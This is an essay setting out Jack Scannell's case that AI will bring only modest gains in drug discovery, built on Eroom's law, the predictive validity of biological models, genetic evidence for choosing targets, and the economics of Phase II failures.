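# Jack Scannell's case that AI will not dramatically accelerate drug discovery

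## Eroom's law and the fall in drug research productivity

Jack Scannell, a neuroscientist who became a drug-industry analyst and now runs a biotechnology company, argues that artificial intelligence (AI) will help drug research but will not dramatically speed up the arrival of new medicines. He thinks the main technical obstacle is that cell cultures and laboratory animals poorly predict what a drug will do in patients, and that most uses of AI improve other steps. In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, an essay for the OECD, he expects AI's effect on the industry's overall productivity to be "modest in the near term".

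Scannell studied medical sciences at Cambridge and took a doctorate in neuroscience at Oxford. After working at the Boston Consulting Group, he worked on and off in equity research from about 2005 to 2019, including at the bank UBS and at Sanford Bernstein, an investment research firm. He also led discovery biology at e-Therapeutics, an Oxford biotechnology company, and later ran a consultancy that advised drug companies on the quality of their disease models. In 2022 he co-founded Etheros, which is developing small molecules that imitate a protective enzyme to treat neurodegenerative disease, and he is its chief executive. In Lubroth's interview, *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, he concedes that animal models in that field are "typically wrong", and says he joined because the compounds had worked in 12 blinded, placebo-controlled studies across four species. He therefore has both a commercial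 and a scholarly interest in how investors judge animal evidence.

### From target to approved drug

Most drug projects today begin with a target, a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that researchers want a drug to act on. Chemists look for a compound that binds to the target, often by testing a large collection of them, and improve it by repeatedly designing, making and testing new versions. Researchers then test the best candidates in biological models, which are cell cultures, animals or other systems that stand in for a human patient. If a candidate looks safe and effective there, it moves to human trials. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II gives the first real evidence of benefit, and Phase III is a large trial meant to confirm that benefit. The company then applies for approval from a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

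The review *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* reports that only about 10% of the drug candidates that enter Phase I are approved, and it attributes about 75% of the cost of developing a drug to failures. Scannell concludes from the failure rate that nearly all of the failed candidates had presumably done well in the mice and cells that researchers first tested them on.

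### A hundredfold fall

In 2012 Scannell and three co-authors reported in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion dollars the industry spent on research and development (R&D), adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years.

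If productivity halved every nine years, it halved about 6.7 times between 1950 and 2010, so an inflation-adjusted dollar of research contributed about a hundredth as much to new approvals in 2010 as in 1950. This means the cost of each new drug rose about 8% a year faster than inflation for six decades. Scannell notes that approvals fluctuated between 20 and 30 a year until around 2010, so productivity fell because spending grew.

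Over the same decades, many tools of drug research became far cheaper or faster. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) repeats the figures the 2012 paper collected on combinatorial chemistry (making many related molecules at once), X-ray crystallography (working out a protein's shape from the way its crystals scatter X-rays) and high-throughput screening (automated testing of large compound collections).

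| Input to drug research | Gain | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-like molecules made per chemist per year | Perhaps 800 times more | 1980s and 1990s |
| Speed of DNA sequencing | Over a billion times faster | 1970s to 2012 |
| Labour needed to find a protein's structure by crystallography | At least 1,000 times less | 50 years to 2012 |
| Protein structures in databases | 300 times more | 25 years to 2012 |
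| Cost of screening compounds against a protein target | 10 times lower | Mid-1990s to 2012 |

In a later article in Drug Target Review, Scannell and the technologist Raminderpal Singh put the gains even higher, at ten billion times for sequencing and 10,000 times for crystallography.

Scannell and Bosley argue that the cost per drug could have risen a hundredfold despite such gains only if powerful opposing forces outweighed them or some of the gains were illusory. The four causes proposed in the 2012 paper include both kinds of explanation.

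### Four causes

The first cause given in the 2012 paper is the "better than the Beatles" problem. A songwriter would struggle if every Beatles record were free and nobody ever tired of them, and drug companies are in roughly that position. When a patent expires, the medicine works as well as before, but its price often falls to around a tenth of the branded price. Generic drugs made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and make up over 90% today. A new antidepressant or blood-pressure drug has to beat these cheap, effective generics, so companies move to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where research has a much worse record. In the OECD essay, Scannell calls the growing stock of generics arguably the most important reason for the decline.

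The next cause was the "cautious regulator". After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, the US Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendment of 1962, which required companies to show that their drugs worked. Later scandals brought further requirements, and regulators rarely relaxed them. Scannell told Lubroth that he might now rename this cause, because the label seems to blame regulators for society's expectations. Few people would want to return to the 1950s, when doctors could treat patients as "experimental material".

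"Throw money at it" described companies' habit of responding to problems by adding staff and raising budgets. They could afford to because the industry's net income was roughly twice its R&D spending in the early 1960s, and returns on research stayed unusually high until about 2000. The industry's total R&D spending now exceeds its net income. Scannell thinks the habit has probably weakened as returns have fallen, perhaps to below the cost of capital in recent years.

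The last of the four, the "basic research–brute force bias", bears most directly on AI. It is the tendency to overestimate how much molecular biology and mass screening raise the odds that a compound will prove safe and effective in people. Scannell illustrates the change in method with James Black, the pharmacologist who developed beta-blockers in the 1960s. Black tested compounds on beating guinea pig heart tissue. Each test was slow but showed several aspects of a drug's action at once. By the 1990s, companies typically started from a single protein and looked for the compounds that bound to it most strongly, leaving tests in more realistic biological systems for later. In the early years, this approach produced potent compounds with other faults that chemists could not fix.

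Clinical trial results support the diagnosis, although accounts of them differ. Lubroth, summarising the 2012 argument, describes success rates as flat for fifty years, while Scannell and Bosley report that drug candidates had become more likely to fail than in the 1970s. In both accounts, the new tools did not improve a candidate's chance of success. Scannell still considers the diagnosis broadly right but would describe it differently now. His later work focuses on predictive validity, which is how closely a test's scores for a set of candidates match their usefulness in patients.

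The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an essay by a biotechnology investor, instead names the rising cost of clinical trials as the primary driver of the trend. It cites a 2024 report for the US health department in which non-clinical research accounts for only 7% of out-of-pocket development costs and the three trial phases for about 68%. It also quotes the co-founder of Regeneron, a large biotechnology company, as saying that trials cost $10,000 per patient when the company started in 1988 and cost as much as $500,000 now. These figures are strong evidence that most of the money goes to trials, but the out-of-pocket split leaves out the candidates that fail. If about ten candidates enter trials for every one that wins approval, the industry pays each increase in the price of an early trial many times over, so expensive trials and poor selection of candidates make each other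 worse.

### What an approval measures

Eroom's law counts every new drug equally, regardless of how much it helps patients. The 46 approvals of 2025 described in *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025* (de la Torre and Albericio, 2026) illustrate the problem. One of the drugs, Kygevvi, treats a genetic disorder with about 120 diagnosed patients worldwide. Another, Lerochol, lowers LDL cholesterol, a major risk factor for heart disease. A third is a new version of Keytruda, a cancer antibody that the FDA first approved in 2014.

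Scannell accepts that counting approvals is an imperfect measure, partly because an approval in the 1960s did not mean what it means today. Healthy years of life gained would be a better measure, but nobody can calculate them with much precision. Most new drugs bring small benefits while a few, such as the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, bring enormous ones, which makes any average unstable. Even so, better drugs probably could not offset the whole decline. The average drug of 2010 would have to be about a hundred times as beneficial as the average drug of 1950, and the earlier period produced many of the antibiotics still in use.

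Financial returns held up for decades while research productivity fell under Eroom's law, because profits grew fast enough to cover the rising cost of research. Returns began to slip only around 2000, so neither high returns nor a recovery in returns is proof that research is efficient.

### The trend since 2010

The decline stopped at about the time the 2012 paper's data ended. De la Torre and Albericio count an average of 25 approvals a year from 2000 to 2010, 34 from 2011 to 2017 and about 50 from 2018 to 2024. Large companies' annual R&D budgets also grew, from $87 billion in 2014 to $163 billion in 2023, according to ITIF's *A Decade of Drug Development* (2024). US consumer prices rose by a little under 30% over those years, so the real increase was about 45%, close to the rise in average approvals between the last two periods. The comparison is rough, since smaller companies also produce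 new drugs, but it fits Scannell's description of the trend as flat.

Other writers have made stronger claims in both directions. Pande, Richardson and Conde (2020), in *Journal Club*, a podcast from the investment firm a16z, treat 2010 as an inflection point and discuss whether Eroom's law is permanently broken. The Century of Biology describes the law as continuing steadily. Scannell told Lubroth that things have stopped getting worse but have not clearly improved.

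*Breaking Eroom's Law*, a 2020 paper by Michael Ringel, Scannell and others, attributes the change partly to genetics. Modern methods make it easier to identify patients who share a single faulty mechanism, often in a rare disease with a simple genetic basis. For such diseases, researchers can build biological models that predict human results fairly well. But the number of eligible patients per new drug has fallen, which the approval count doesn't show. Genetics has helped much less with common diseases in which single genes play a smaller part.

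The newest figures show no clear break from this plateau. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* (2026) projects a 7.0% annual return on the late-stage drugs of 20 large companies in 2025, the third yearly rise in a row. Without the GLP-1 class of obesity and diabetes drugs, the projected return is 2.9%, down from 3.8% the year before. The average cost of bringing a drug from discovery to launch, including the cost of failures, rose by a fifth to $2.67 billion. Rare diseases account for 36% of the drugs in these late-stage pipelines but only 18% of their forecast value.

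Measures of the trials themselves are mixed. IQVIA (2026), a health data company, reports steady success rates, but clinical development took ten years from end to end in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). Applied Clinical Trials, drawing on IQVIA's research, also reports that productivity improved in 2025, while a summary from the IQVIA Institute says earlier improvements were "not sustained". It is also unclear whether spending rose or fell. Deloitte finds that 17 of its 20 companies increased their R&D budgets, whereas BioSpace's *Pharma R&D Spend Drops 3.6% as Pipeline Prioritizations Take Shape* reports a fall among the major companies, partly due to accounting charges. One year's figures are too noisy to show whether the trend has turned.

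### Low-hanging fruit

A simpler explanation for the long decline is that researchers found the easy drugs first. Antibiotics fit this explanation well, since nearly all of them reached the market before 1970. If the remaining drugs are inherently harder to find, costs will rise however good the tools become, and there may be few problems in the research process to fix.

In an interview on the podcast Beginner's Mind, Scannell objected that the low-hanging fruit explanation can become circular. People usually have no way to measure how hard the remaining discoveries are except by how fast they are making them, so any slowdown will look like a shortage of easy discoveries, whatever its real cause. Testing the explanation requires separate evidence of what is running out.

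The evidence that exists does not point to a general shortage of opportunities for new drugs. Scannell's OECD essay notes that the number of possible chemical compounds is practically infinite and that many plausible drug targets remain unused. He accepts that there are now fewer opportunities in diseases that have a reliable biological model but no cheap, effective treatment. Good models led to good drugs, the drugs became generics, and companies then had little reason to keep working on those diseases. This is a version of the low-hanging fruit argument, but its practical consequence is different, because a better biological model could make a difficult disease tractable again. Drug approvals for genetically defined rare diseases since 2010 are some evidence that this can happen. To meet Scannell's own objection, his account also needs a way to measure the quality of a biological model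 without simply counting the drugs that came out of it.

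## Predictive validity and why it can outweigh testing more compounds

Scannell and Bosley quantify predictive validity as the correlation, across a large set of candidates, between scores on a test and results on a more definitive measure, ultimately regulatory approval. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks the candidates perfectly, and 0 means its scores are no better than chance.

*Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022) applies the definition to every "decision tool", meaning anything people use to score candidates. Decision tools include cell cultures, animals, AI models, a chemist's gut feeling and a management committee's deliberations.

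Predictive validity is different from reproducibility. A laboratory may measure how tightly a compound binds to a protein and get the same answer every time, even if tight binding has little to do with whether patients recover. Larger samples make a result more repeatable but not more relevant, so the 2016 paper left sampling error out of its definition of predictive validity. The 2022 paper includes it, because a manager deciding whether to believe a result has to consider both noise and relevance.

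In practice, test results can correlate weakly with a drug's effects in people. In a talk on disease models, Scannell showed a plot of results from the best cell-based liver toxicity test he could find from around 2017 against the harm the same drugs did to people. Wherever a company set the test's cut-off, it would have rejected many fairly safe drugs and passed some very toxic ones.

### How a test changes the odds

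Two rates describe how well a test sorts candidates. The true positive rate is the share of good candidates that pass, and the false positive rate is the share of bad candidates that pass. Scannell and Bosley's formula combines them:

Good-to-bad ratio after the test = good-to-bad ratio before the test × (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate)

Suppose a company has 4,000 candidates, with 1 good one for every 99 bad ones, and its test passes 50% of the good and 5% of the bad. The candidates that pass include 10 good ones for every 99 bad ones, a tenfold improvement. About 9% of them are good, a share known as the positive predictive value. The table compares two ways of improving on this result.

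| | Good candidates passed | Bad candidates passed | Share of passes that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test, 4,000 candidates | 20 | 198 | 9% |
| False positive rate halved to 2.5% | 20 | 99 | 17% |
| Original test, 40,000 candidates | 200 | 1,980 | 9% |

Testing ten times as many compounds at the same cut-off yields ten times as many good candidates, but also ten times as many bad ones that the company must pay to develop. Each later stage costs more per candidate, so the share of good candidates matters a great deal.

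The formula also applies to a series of tests, and the improvements multiply. If the company ran the original test's survivors through another test that improved the ratio tenfold, just over half of the remaining candidates would be good. But the new test has to add information, because a near copy of the original would pass almost all the survivors, good and bad. Scannell and Bosley find that an extra test can even lower the share of good candidates if its scores correlate strongly with the earlier test's but only weakly with results in patients. Agreement between two biological models is therefore poor evidence that either is valid.

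### When higher throughput helps

Throughput is the number of candidates a company can test in a given time or for a given cost. Higher throughput can raise the share of good candidates among those the company selects, if it uses the extra capacity to be more selective. A company that wants ten compounds for further work can take the top 1% of 1,000 or the top 0.1% of 10,000. If scores follow a bell curve, the stricter choice raises the cut-off from about 2.3 to 3.1 standard deviations above the average.

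The company's gain from raising the cut-off depends on the correlation between test scores and usefulness in patients. In Scannell and Bosley's main model, a candidate's expected usefulness, measured in standard deviations, is its test score multiplied by this correlation. Raising the cut-off by 0.8 standard deviations therefore raises expected usefulness by about 0.7 when the correlation is 0.9, but by only about 0.15 when it is 0.2. When the test is poor, compounds reach the very top of the ranking mostly for reasons unrelated to how useful they would be in patients.

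Scannell and Bosley calculated the positive predictive value over a wide range of conditions. In much of that range, a rise of 0.1 in the correlation raised that value more than a tenfold increase in throughput did, and sometimes it could offset a hundredfold change. In an example from the 2022 paper, 1 candidate in 1,000 is good and the company picks the best of 10,000. Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles the chance that the chosen compound is good, from 5% to 10%. At a correlation of 0.4, the company would have to test about 40 times as many compounds to get the same improvement.

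Improving a test's predictive validity does not always outweigh testing more compounds. Testing more is valuable when validity is already high and good candidates are extremely rare. Scannell and Bosley advise improving the test before speeding it up.

Poor tests also reject good drugs. In one of the paper's simulations, a tenth of all candidates are good and each test passes its top-scoring tenth. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 needs 14 candidates for each good one it finds, close to the 10 that a perfect test would need. Two tests in a row with correlations of 0.7 need 33 candidates, and three with correlations of 0.6 need 70. Those figures imply that the single test keeps about 71% of the good candidates, while the series of three keeps about 14%. A company would never learn about most of these losses, because it does not put rejected compounds into trials.

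Scannell and colleagues estimate that raising the combined validity of all research before Phase I by 0.1 is worth nearly as much as doubling the profit on each drug that reaches the market, though many biologists would regard the difference between correlations of 0.5 and 0.6 as trivial.

### Evidence from past research

In 1932 Gerhard Domagk at Bayer tested no more than several hundred dyes in mice infected with streptococcus. One dye protected the mice but did nothing to bacteria in a dish, because the body had to convert it into its active form. Further work led to Prontosil, the first useful antibacterial drug of its kind.

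Around 2000, companies instead screened for compounds that blocked isolated bacterial proteins. GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 of these screens, each with up to 500,000 compounds, and found five leads but no broad-spectrum candidate worth testing in people. Across the industry, 34 companies ran more than 125 screens without producing a credible candidate.

Scannell and colleagues think the newer tests represented the disease less well than the older ones. Many compounds that blocked an isolated protein could not get into a living bacterium, or the bacterium pumped them out again. Some genes that bacteria needed in the laboratory were also unnecessary inside a patient. The model shows how this weaker link to the disease could outweigh the larger number of compounds tested. The best of 200 compounds on a test with a correlation of 0.8 should be about 2.2 standard deviations more useful than average,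 compared with only about 1.1 for the best of ten million on a test with a correlation of 0.2.

The comparison is not a controlled experiment, and nobody measured those correlations. The later companies were looking for drugs that worked against many kinds of bacteria, which is harder, and their compound collections were better suited to other diseases. Scannell and colleagues reply that Domagk had a very limited range of compounds to choose from, and that the industry found many broad-spectrum antibiotics from the 1940s to the 1960s with methods like his.

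Hepatitis C is a better test because a new biological model arrived while the disease stayed the same. Researchers isolated the virus in 1989 but could hardly grow it in cells, so they had no practical way to test antiviral drugs. A decade later, a German-led group created replicons, shortened versions of the viral genome that copy themselves reliably in cultured cells. Companies used replicons to refine all of the first wave of drugs that act directly on the virus, including sofosbuvir. Earlier treatment was harsh and often failed, but with these drugs doctors can cure the disease quickly. Replicons were predictive even though they lack some of the virus's parts, because a biological model only has to reproduce the features on which the drug's effect depends.

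Cancer researchers tested drugs on models that represented only some patients. From 1955 the US National Cancer Institute screened compounds on two fast-growing mouse leukaemias, and in 1985 it moved to 60 human cancer cell lines. Drugs from such tests cured some rare, fast-growing cancers, such as childhood leukaemias, but did little for most patients with advanced disease. Some blood cancers double in size within four days, while some colon cancers take ten weeks or more. Most cancers lay outside the cell lines' "domain of validity", which is Scannell and colleagues' term for the conditions under which a model's predictions hold.

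A model can also fail because researchers give the drug differently from how doctors would. In 19 published animal studies of tirilazad, a stroke drug, the median delay between the stroke and treatment was ten minutes, compared with five hours in the failed human trials.

### Why good models fall out of use

Good models lose their commercial use once the drugs found with them become generics, so the models still in use could get worse on average even while science improves. Models of stomach acid secretion, for example, led to two classes of ulcer drugs that worked so well that there was little reason to look for more. Researchers kept using cancer cell lines, by contrast, because the drugs found with them did not cure most patients and the demand for new ones continued.

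Habit also keeps poor models in use. In Drug Target Review, Scannell says researchers mostly choose a model because their contractor offers it or their PhD supervisor used it. The brute-force bias helps keep poor models in use too, because throughput is easy to count and report to managers, while any estimate of validity is, in Scannell and Bosley's view, an educated guess at best.

If average validity fell for these reasons, even a small drop could have cancelled large gains in speed and cost, which would help explain Eroom's law. This remains a hypothesis because nobody has compared the average validity of the industry's models in 1950 with the average today.

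### Human genetics and the choice of disease

Human genetics offers broader evidence that better ways of choosing drug targets improve results. Some people are born with gene variants that make a protein more or less active, and their health indicates what a drug acting on that protein might do. For example, people with certain rare mutations in the gene PCSK9 have very low LDL cholesterol and much less heart disease. That discovery led companies to develop drugs that block the PCSK9 protein.

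*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) compared drug programmes that had genetic support with programmes that did not. Those with support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to the market, and 3.7 times as likely when the evidence came from Mendelian diseases, which are caused by changes in a single gene. In most fields the advantage was greatest in Phases II and III, which test efficacy and where a more valid choice of target ought to help.

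Newer estimates are similar when the trial data are well curated. In *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications*, Tsepilov, Suveges and colleagues (2026) put the ratio at 2.76, rising to 4.8 for targets with particularly direct genetic evidence and links to a limited range of diseases. Most recently, in *ct-validation*, Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026) obtained 2.63 with Minikel's data and 2.92 with a curated public source of trial results. When they pooled several broad public databases, the ratio fell to about 1.5. The fall is partly arithmetic, because the pooled data recorded a much higher overall success rate, which limits how large the ratio can be.

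The exact figure is uncertain. The Codon's *Does genetic evidence really increase drug success by 2-3×?* points out that Minikel's dataset counts the target of statins as three successes, for three nearly identical cholesterol disorders, and that its rule for matching diseases misses PCSK9's obvious relevance to acute coronary syndrome. Minikel's analysis also ignores whether a drug pushes its target in the direction that the genetics supports. Such matching errors would probably make a real effect look smaller, but duplicate successes could exaggerate it.

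Another weakness is that the genetic evidence often came late. Minikel and colleagues could date 38 of the approved uses supported by genome-wide studies, which scan many people's DNA for variants linked to a disease. In 18 of them, the evidence appeared only in the year of launch or later. The result is therefore mostly a pattern found in past programmes, and few companies had acted on the evidence in advance. Tsepilov and colleagues also trained their method for linking variants to genes partly on targets from advanced clinical trials, which may make their test somewhat circular. Mendelian evidence depends less on such methods, and its ratio was higher still, at 4.39, in the curated data of Kostiuk and colleagues.

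More sophisticated methods of picking the responsible gene have yet to show an advantage. *Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery* checked two of them against trial outcomes for 445 diseases. Neither identified future drug targets better than choosing the gene nearest to the variant.

Genetic support also leaves most of the search to do. In type 2 diabetes, 4 of the 19 genes with Mendelian evidence are targets of marketed drugs. Of the 217 genes that genome-wide studies had found before 2020, only one lacked Mendelian evidence and was the target of a marketed drug. When Minikel's team collected its data, only 4.8% of the programmes in trials had genetic support.

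Some companies use genetics to decide which diseases to work on. Singh and Scannell call this "problem choice" and credit Vertex and Regeneron with doing it well. Their main example is Vertex's work on cystic fibrosis, which results from a defect in the channel that carries chloride in and out of cells. Vertex tested compounds on patients' own cells, which had the same defect, and a compound that restored the channel there was likely to help the patient unless it proved toxic. The channel also controls the salt in sweat, so a sweat test within days of treatment predicted later improvement in the lungs.

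AstraZeneca took a broader approach with its "Five Rs": the right target, tissue, safety, patient and commercial potential. Singh and Scannell interpret this as a way to remove errors that come between a company's decisions and results in patients, although most of the five concern more than the choice of biological model.

### How far the argument holds

The calculations assume that no more than about one in ten candidates is good. This fits early research much better than late trials, where a large share of the drugs may work. The main analysis also assumes that test scores and usefulness follow bell curves. Scannell and Bosley repeated it with other distributions and often, but not always, got similar results, so their figures for how much extra throughput would match a given gain in correlation are approximate.

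The comparison also leaves out the cost of each improvement. Engineers have repeatedly made screens ten times faster, but there is no standard method for raising a model's correlation with human results by 0.1. The mathematics shows that better validity would be very valuable, but not that it is the cheapest way to find more drugs, and companies have weak commercial incentives to find out.

Measuring validity directly is close to impossible, because it would require giving people a representative sample of drug candidates, including those that failed in the laboratory. Companies test only the tiny fraction that passed in people. Even with such data, distinguishing confidently between correlations of 0.5 and 0.7 would take hundreds of candidates.

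Scannell and colleagues reply that companies already rely on a belief about a model's validity whenever they choose one, usually without examining that belief. Even a rough estimate of validity can improve the choice. They recommend writing down the features of a good model of the disease in advance, then scoring the available models against them. For Alzheimer's disease, they estimate that an expert would need several weeks to draw up the criteria and another week or two to assess each rodent model. For diseases that already have many drugs, companies can also test those drugs in a model and check whether it ranks them correctly. Scannell has a financial interest in this advice, since his consultancy has sold services to firms that market disease models.

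Another weakness of the historical cases is that Scannell knew the outcomes before he explained them. When an audience member at his talk asked for a model that met most of his criteria but had still failed, he said he had not looked for one. He proposed a fairer test, in which researchers would develop criteria using half of several companies' past projects, then try to predict which models had worked in the other half. Nobody had done this at the time. The genetic studies come closer to a fair test because they include thousands of successes and failures that nobody selected to illustrate the theory.

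## Why Scannell expects modest gains from AI

Scannell's view of AI rests on five premises:

1. Most drug candidates fail in people after passing tests in cells and animals.
2. Poor biological models are a main cause of those failures.
3. AI has advanced most where data are plentiful, chiefly in chemistry and protein structure.
4. An AI model trained on data from a poor biological model inherits its errors.
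5. Earlier technical gains of great size did not raise the output of new drugs.

Scannell concludes that AI will mostly speed up steps that do not limit the supply of new drugs, and will help less with choosing which drugs to test in people. He made most of this argument in his 2023 OECD essay. He and Singh put it more sharply in Drug Target Review in October 2025, and he gave more weight to markets and organisations when he spoke to Lubroth in mid-2026. His forecast hardly changed over those three years. He told Lubroth that AI is obviously important and helpful, but called the wilder optimistic forecasts "preposterous".

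In 2026 Scannell also co-wrote *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a Perspective article in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*. Andreas Bender, a specialist in computational drug discovery, led the work. Another co-author, David Shaywitz, once worked in experimental medicine at Merck and now writes about the industry. His *AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz, 2026) describes the article's argument.

### Failures that better chemistry did not fix

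Nobody disputes the high failure rate, but it doesn't by itself show that biological models are poor. A drug can also fail because too little of it reaches the diseased tissue, or because the company designed or ran the trial badly.

Drug failures in the 1990s followed the pattern we would expect if chemistry got better while biological models did not. *Sources & Evidence*, a set of notes to an essay by the AI researcher and biotech founder Daphne Koller, cites a study that traced about 40% of failures in 1991 to how the body absorbed and processed the drug. Companies started testing for these problems early, and by 2000 the share was about 10%. Failures from lack of efficacy did not improve over the same period.

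The same notes also cite an argument that some of those efficacy failures were failures of chemistry, in which the mechanism was right but the molecule could not build up in diseased tissue without also building up too much in healthy tissue. The researchers who made this argument did not estimate how many. Better molecules, including those designed with AI, could succeed in some of these cases, so Scannell's second premise probably explains most efficacy failures but not all.

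Psychiatry is a starker example. Singh and Scannell write that researchers discovered every major class of antidepressant by giving compounds to people and observing the effects, and that no class came from a biological model without prior knowledge of how similar compounds affected humans. Stricter ethical standards have since ruled out most such testing, so companies now depend on models they could once skip.

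### Where AI has good data

According to Shaywitz, AI needs enough relevant observations, a goal precise enough to optimise, and fast, cheap and trustworthy feedback to do well. Predicting protein structure met these conditions unusually well. Researchers had spent decades working out structures by experiment, and proteins fold in similar ways even across very distantly related species, so data from one organism help with another. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI model for predicting a protein's shape, was trained on those structures.

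Data on what drugs do in living bodies are far scarcer. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a two-part review by Bender and Cortés-Ciriano (2021), compared the datasets then available. ImageNet, the collection behind the breakthrough in image recognition, had 14 million pictures. ChEMBL, a public chemistry database, had 16 million entries on the biological activity of compounds. But only 1,036 drugs had labels for whether they injured the liver, and a database of how compounds changed gene activity in whole organs covered 627 compounds.

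The labels are also harder to trust. A person can tell by looking whether a picture contains a cat, but whether a compound harms the liver depends on the dose, the species, the patient's age and sex, and any other drugs the patient takes. Even cell lines change over time, so the same experiment may produce a different result a few years later. Pooling results from many laboratories gives researchers a larger dataset, but they may be combining measurements of different things.

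In the OECD essay, Scannell calls the data for most poorly treated diseases "lousy" by AI standards, and says biological models that are bad at identifying good drugs are unlikely to produce reliable training data. In the 2026 interview, he accepted that algorithms had improved a great deal since the essay, but said that in many areas of biology the shortage of data limits performance more than the algorithm does. Building new datasets is often slow.

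### How an AI model inherits errors

Suppose an AI model's predictions correlate at 0.9 with the results of a cell test, and the test's results correlate at 0.3 with benefit in patients. If the model has no other information about patients, its predictions will correlate with benefit at only about 0.27. A better algorithm could raise the 0.9 but would not change the 0.3. Scannell says that AI fed with such data "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". A company can now score millions of compounds cheaply, but most of the top scorers will still be poor drugs.

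The supplement to the 2026 Perspective gives an example of a related fault. Researchers collected bitter and non-bitter compounds and looked for the chemical features that best separated them. The top features were pieces of sugar rings. Many bitter compounds come from plants and other organisms, which often attach sugars to the molecules they make, so the analysis had mostly detected where the compounds came from. A chemist could spot this error at once, but according to the supplement, similar biases are very common in chemical data and usually harder to see.

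Singh and Scannell say that some early AI-first companies made the problem worse by choosing biological models that suited machine learning but represented human disease poorly. Scannell told Lubroth that he still comes across such firms. But he was generally judging them from the outside, and neither he nor Singh says what share of the industry works this way.

The premise applies only to AI models that learn about patients entirely through a poor biological model. An AI model that also learns from human genetics, patient tissue or trial results could have higher validity than any single laboratory test.

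### Earlier tools and the productivity record

Scannell asks why AI should have a net effect on productivity when DNA sequencing, crystallography, genetically modified animals and proteins made in engineered cells did not. Part of his answer is that much of what people now call AI is not new. Drug researchers have used computers to model proteins, search for compounds and analyse genomes for decades, and productivity fell steeply over the same period. By Shaywitz's account, the 2026 Perspective adapts the economist Robert Solow's remark about computers to say that AI is visible everywhere in the industry except in the productivity statistics. It calls the evidence of clinically relevant impact "disappointingly limited".

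This history is weaker evidence than it appears. If competition from generics and tighter regulation outweighed the benefits of the earlier tools, productivity would have fallen further without those tools. Cheap sequencing eventually contributed to the rise in approvals for rare genetic diseases after 2010. The record therefore gives more reason to doubt that AI will soon increase the number of new drugs than to doubt that it ever will.

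### Why Phase II matters most

The 2026 Perspective modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success rate across drug development. According to Shaywitz, raising the clinical success rate had the largest effect, especially around Phase II. Bender and Cortés-Ciriano had reached a similar conclusion in the first part of *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2021), which found that the quality of decisions about which compounds to take forward matters more than speed or cost. It also found that AI research had concentrated on how to make a given compound.

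Suppose 100 candidates enter human trials, with hypothetical success rates of 60% in Phase I, 30% in Phase II, 60% in Phase III and 90% at regulatory review. The table compares the effects of raising Phase II success to 45% and doubling the number of candidates.

| | Enter Phase I | Enter Phase II | Enter Phase III | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 candidates | 100 | 60 | 18 | 9.7 |
| 100 candidates, Phase II success of 45% | 100 | 60 | 27 | 14.6 |
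| 200 candidates | 200 | 120 | 36 | 19.4 |

Doubling the number of candidates doubles the approvals, but it also doubles the cost of every phase, so the number of new drugs per dollar stays the same. Improving the Phase II success rate produces 50% more drugs, and the only extra cost is nine more Phase III programmes. This assumes that the additional drugs passing Phase II are as good as the others. If companies raised the success rate by lowering the standard for passing, more of these drugs would fail in Phase III.

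Cutting the failure rate by a given proportion raises approvals most in Phase II, because that is where the failure rate is highest. Cutting the failure rate by a fifth in Phase I, from 40% to 32%, raises approvals by 13%. The same proportional cut in Phase II, from 70% to 56%, raises them by 47%.

The calculation can also support optimism. *AI in drug discovery*, an essay by Szalay in the same OECD volume as Scannell's, draws on the 2021 modelling and reports that cutting failures by a fifth at every step would halve the cost of a project. Similarly, in the example above, such cuts in all three phases and at the regulator would nearly double approvals, from 9.7 to 18.7. Szalay, who works at the AI company Turbine, expects AI to achieve reductions of this kind by selecting better experiments, and puts the possible savings at slightly over a billion dollars per new drug. He and Scannell agree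 on how much a lower failure rate would be worth but disagree about whether AI can deliver it soon. Szalay also says that predicting efficacy in living bodies is the hardest step, and that most AI methods are poorly suited to finding markers of which patients will respond.

### A ligand is not yet a drug

A ligand is a molecule that binds to a target. To be a drug, it must also dissolve, survive in the body, reach the right tissue, avoid binding to most other proteins, be acceptably safe and help the patient. According to the 2026 Perspective, public databases list more than a million active ligands, but there are only thousands of marketed drugs. AI that finds or designs ligands faster therefore adds to what companies already have in abundance.

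Tight binding to one target may not be the right goal. Scannell told Lubroth that "drugs don't know they are meant to have a target", and that some important psychiatric drugs are "magic shotguns" that act on many proteins. Shaywitz (2026), in *Useful Fictions or Distorting Frames?*, gives the example of clozapine, the only drug approved specifically for treatment-resistant schizophrenia. It binds to several families of receptor, and after more than 50 years researchers still debate how it works. A search for the strongest binder to any one of those receptors might well have missed it.

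The Perspective also separates testing an AI model from testing the process that uses it. Two models can have nearly the same overall accuracy while one is better at finding the few compounds worth pursuing and the other at rejecting dangerous ones. Which is more useful depends on the decision. A company can learn whether a model improves its research only by checking whether the model changes which experiments the company runs and which projects it stops, and whether those changes turn out well, because benchmark scores don't measure this.

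### Why companies underinvest in better biological models

Scannell argues that companies don't race to build better biological models, despite their value, because the builder keeps too little of the benefit. A company can patent a new molecule, but once it publishes early trial results showing that a new mechanism works in people, competitors can design their own molecules against the same target without having paid for the biological model that revealed it. Cancer researchers told him that this was why they had not invested in replacing models they knew to be poor. In the OECD essay, he notes that about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials in 2018, based on results from models that nearly everyone involved thought inadequate.

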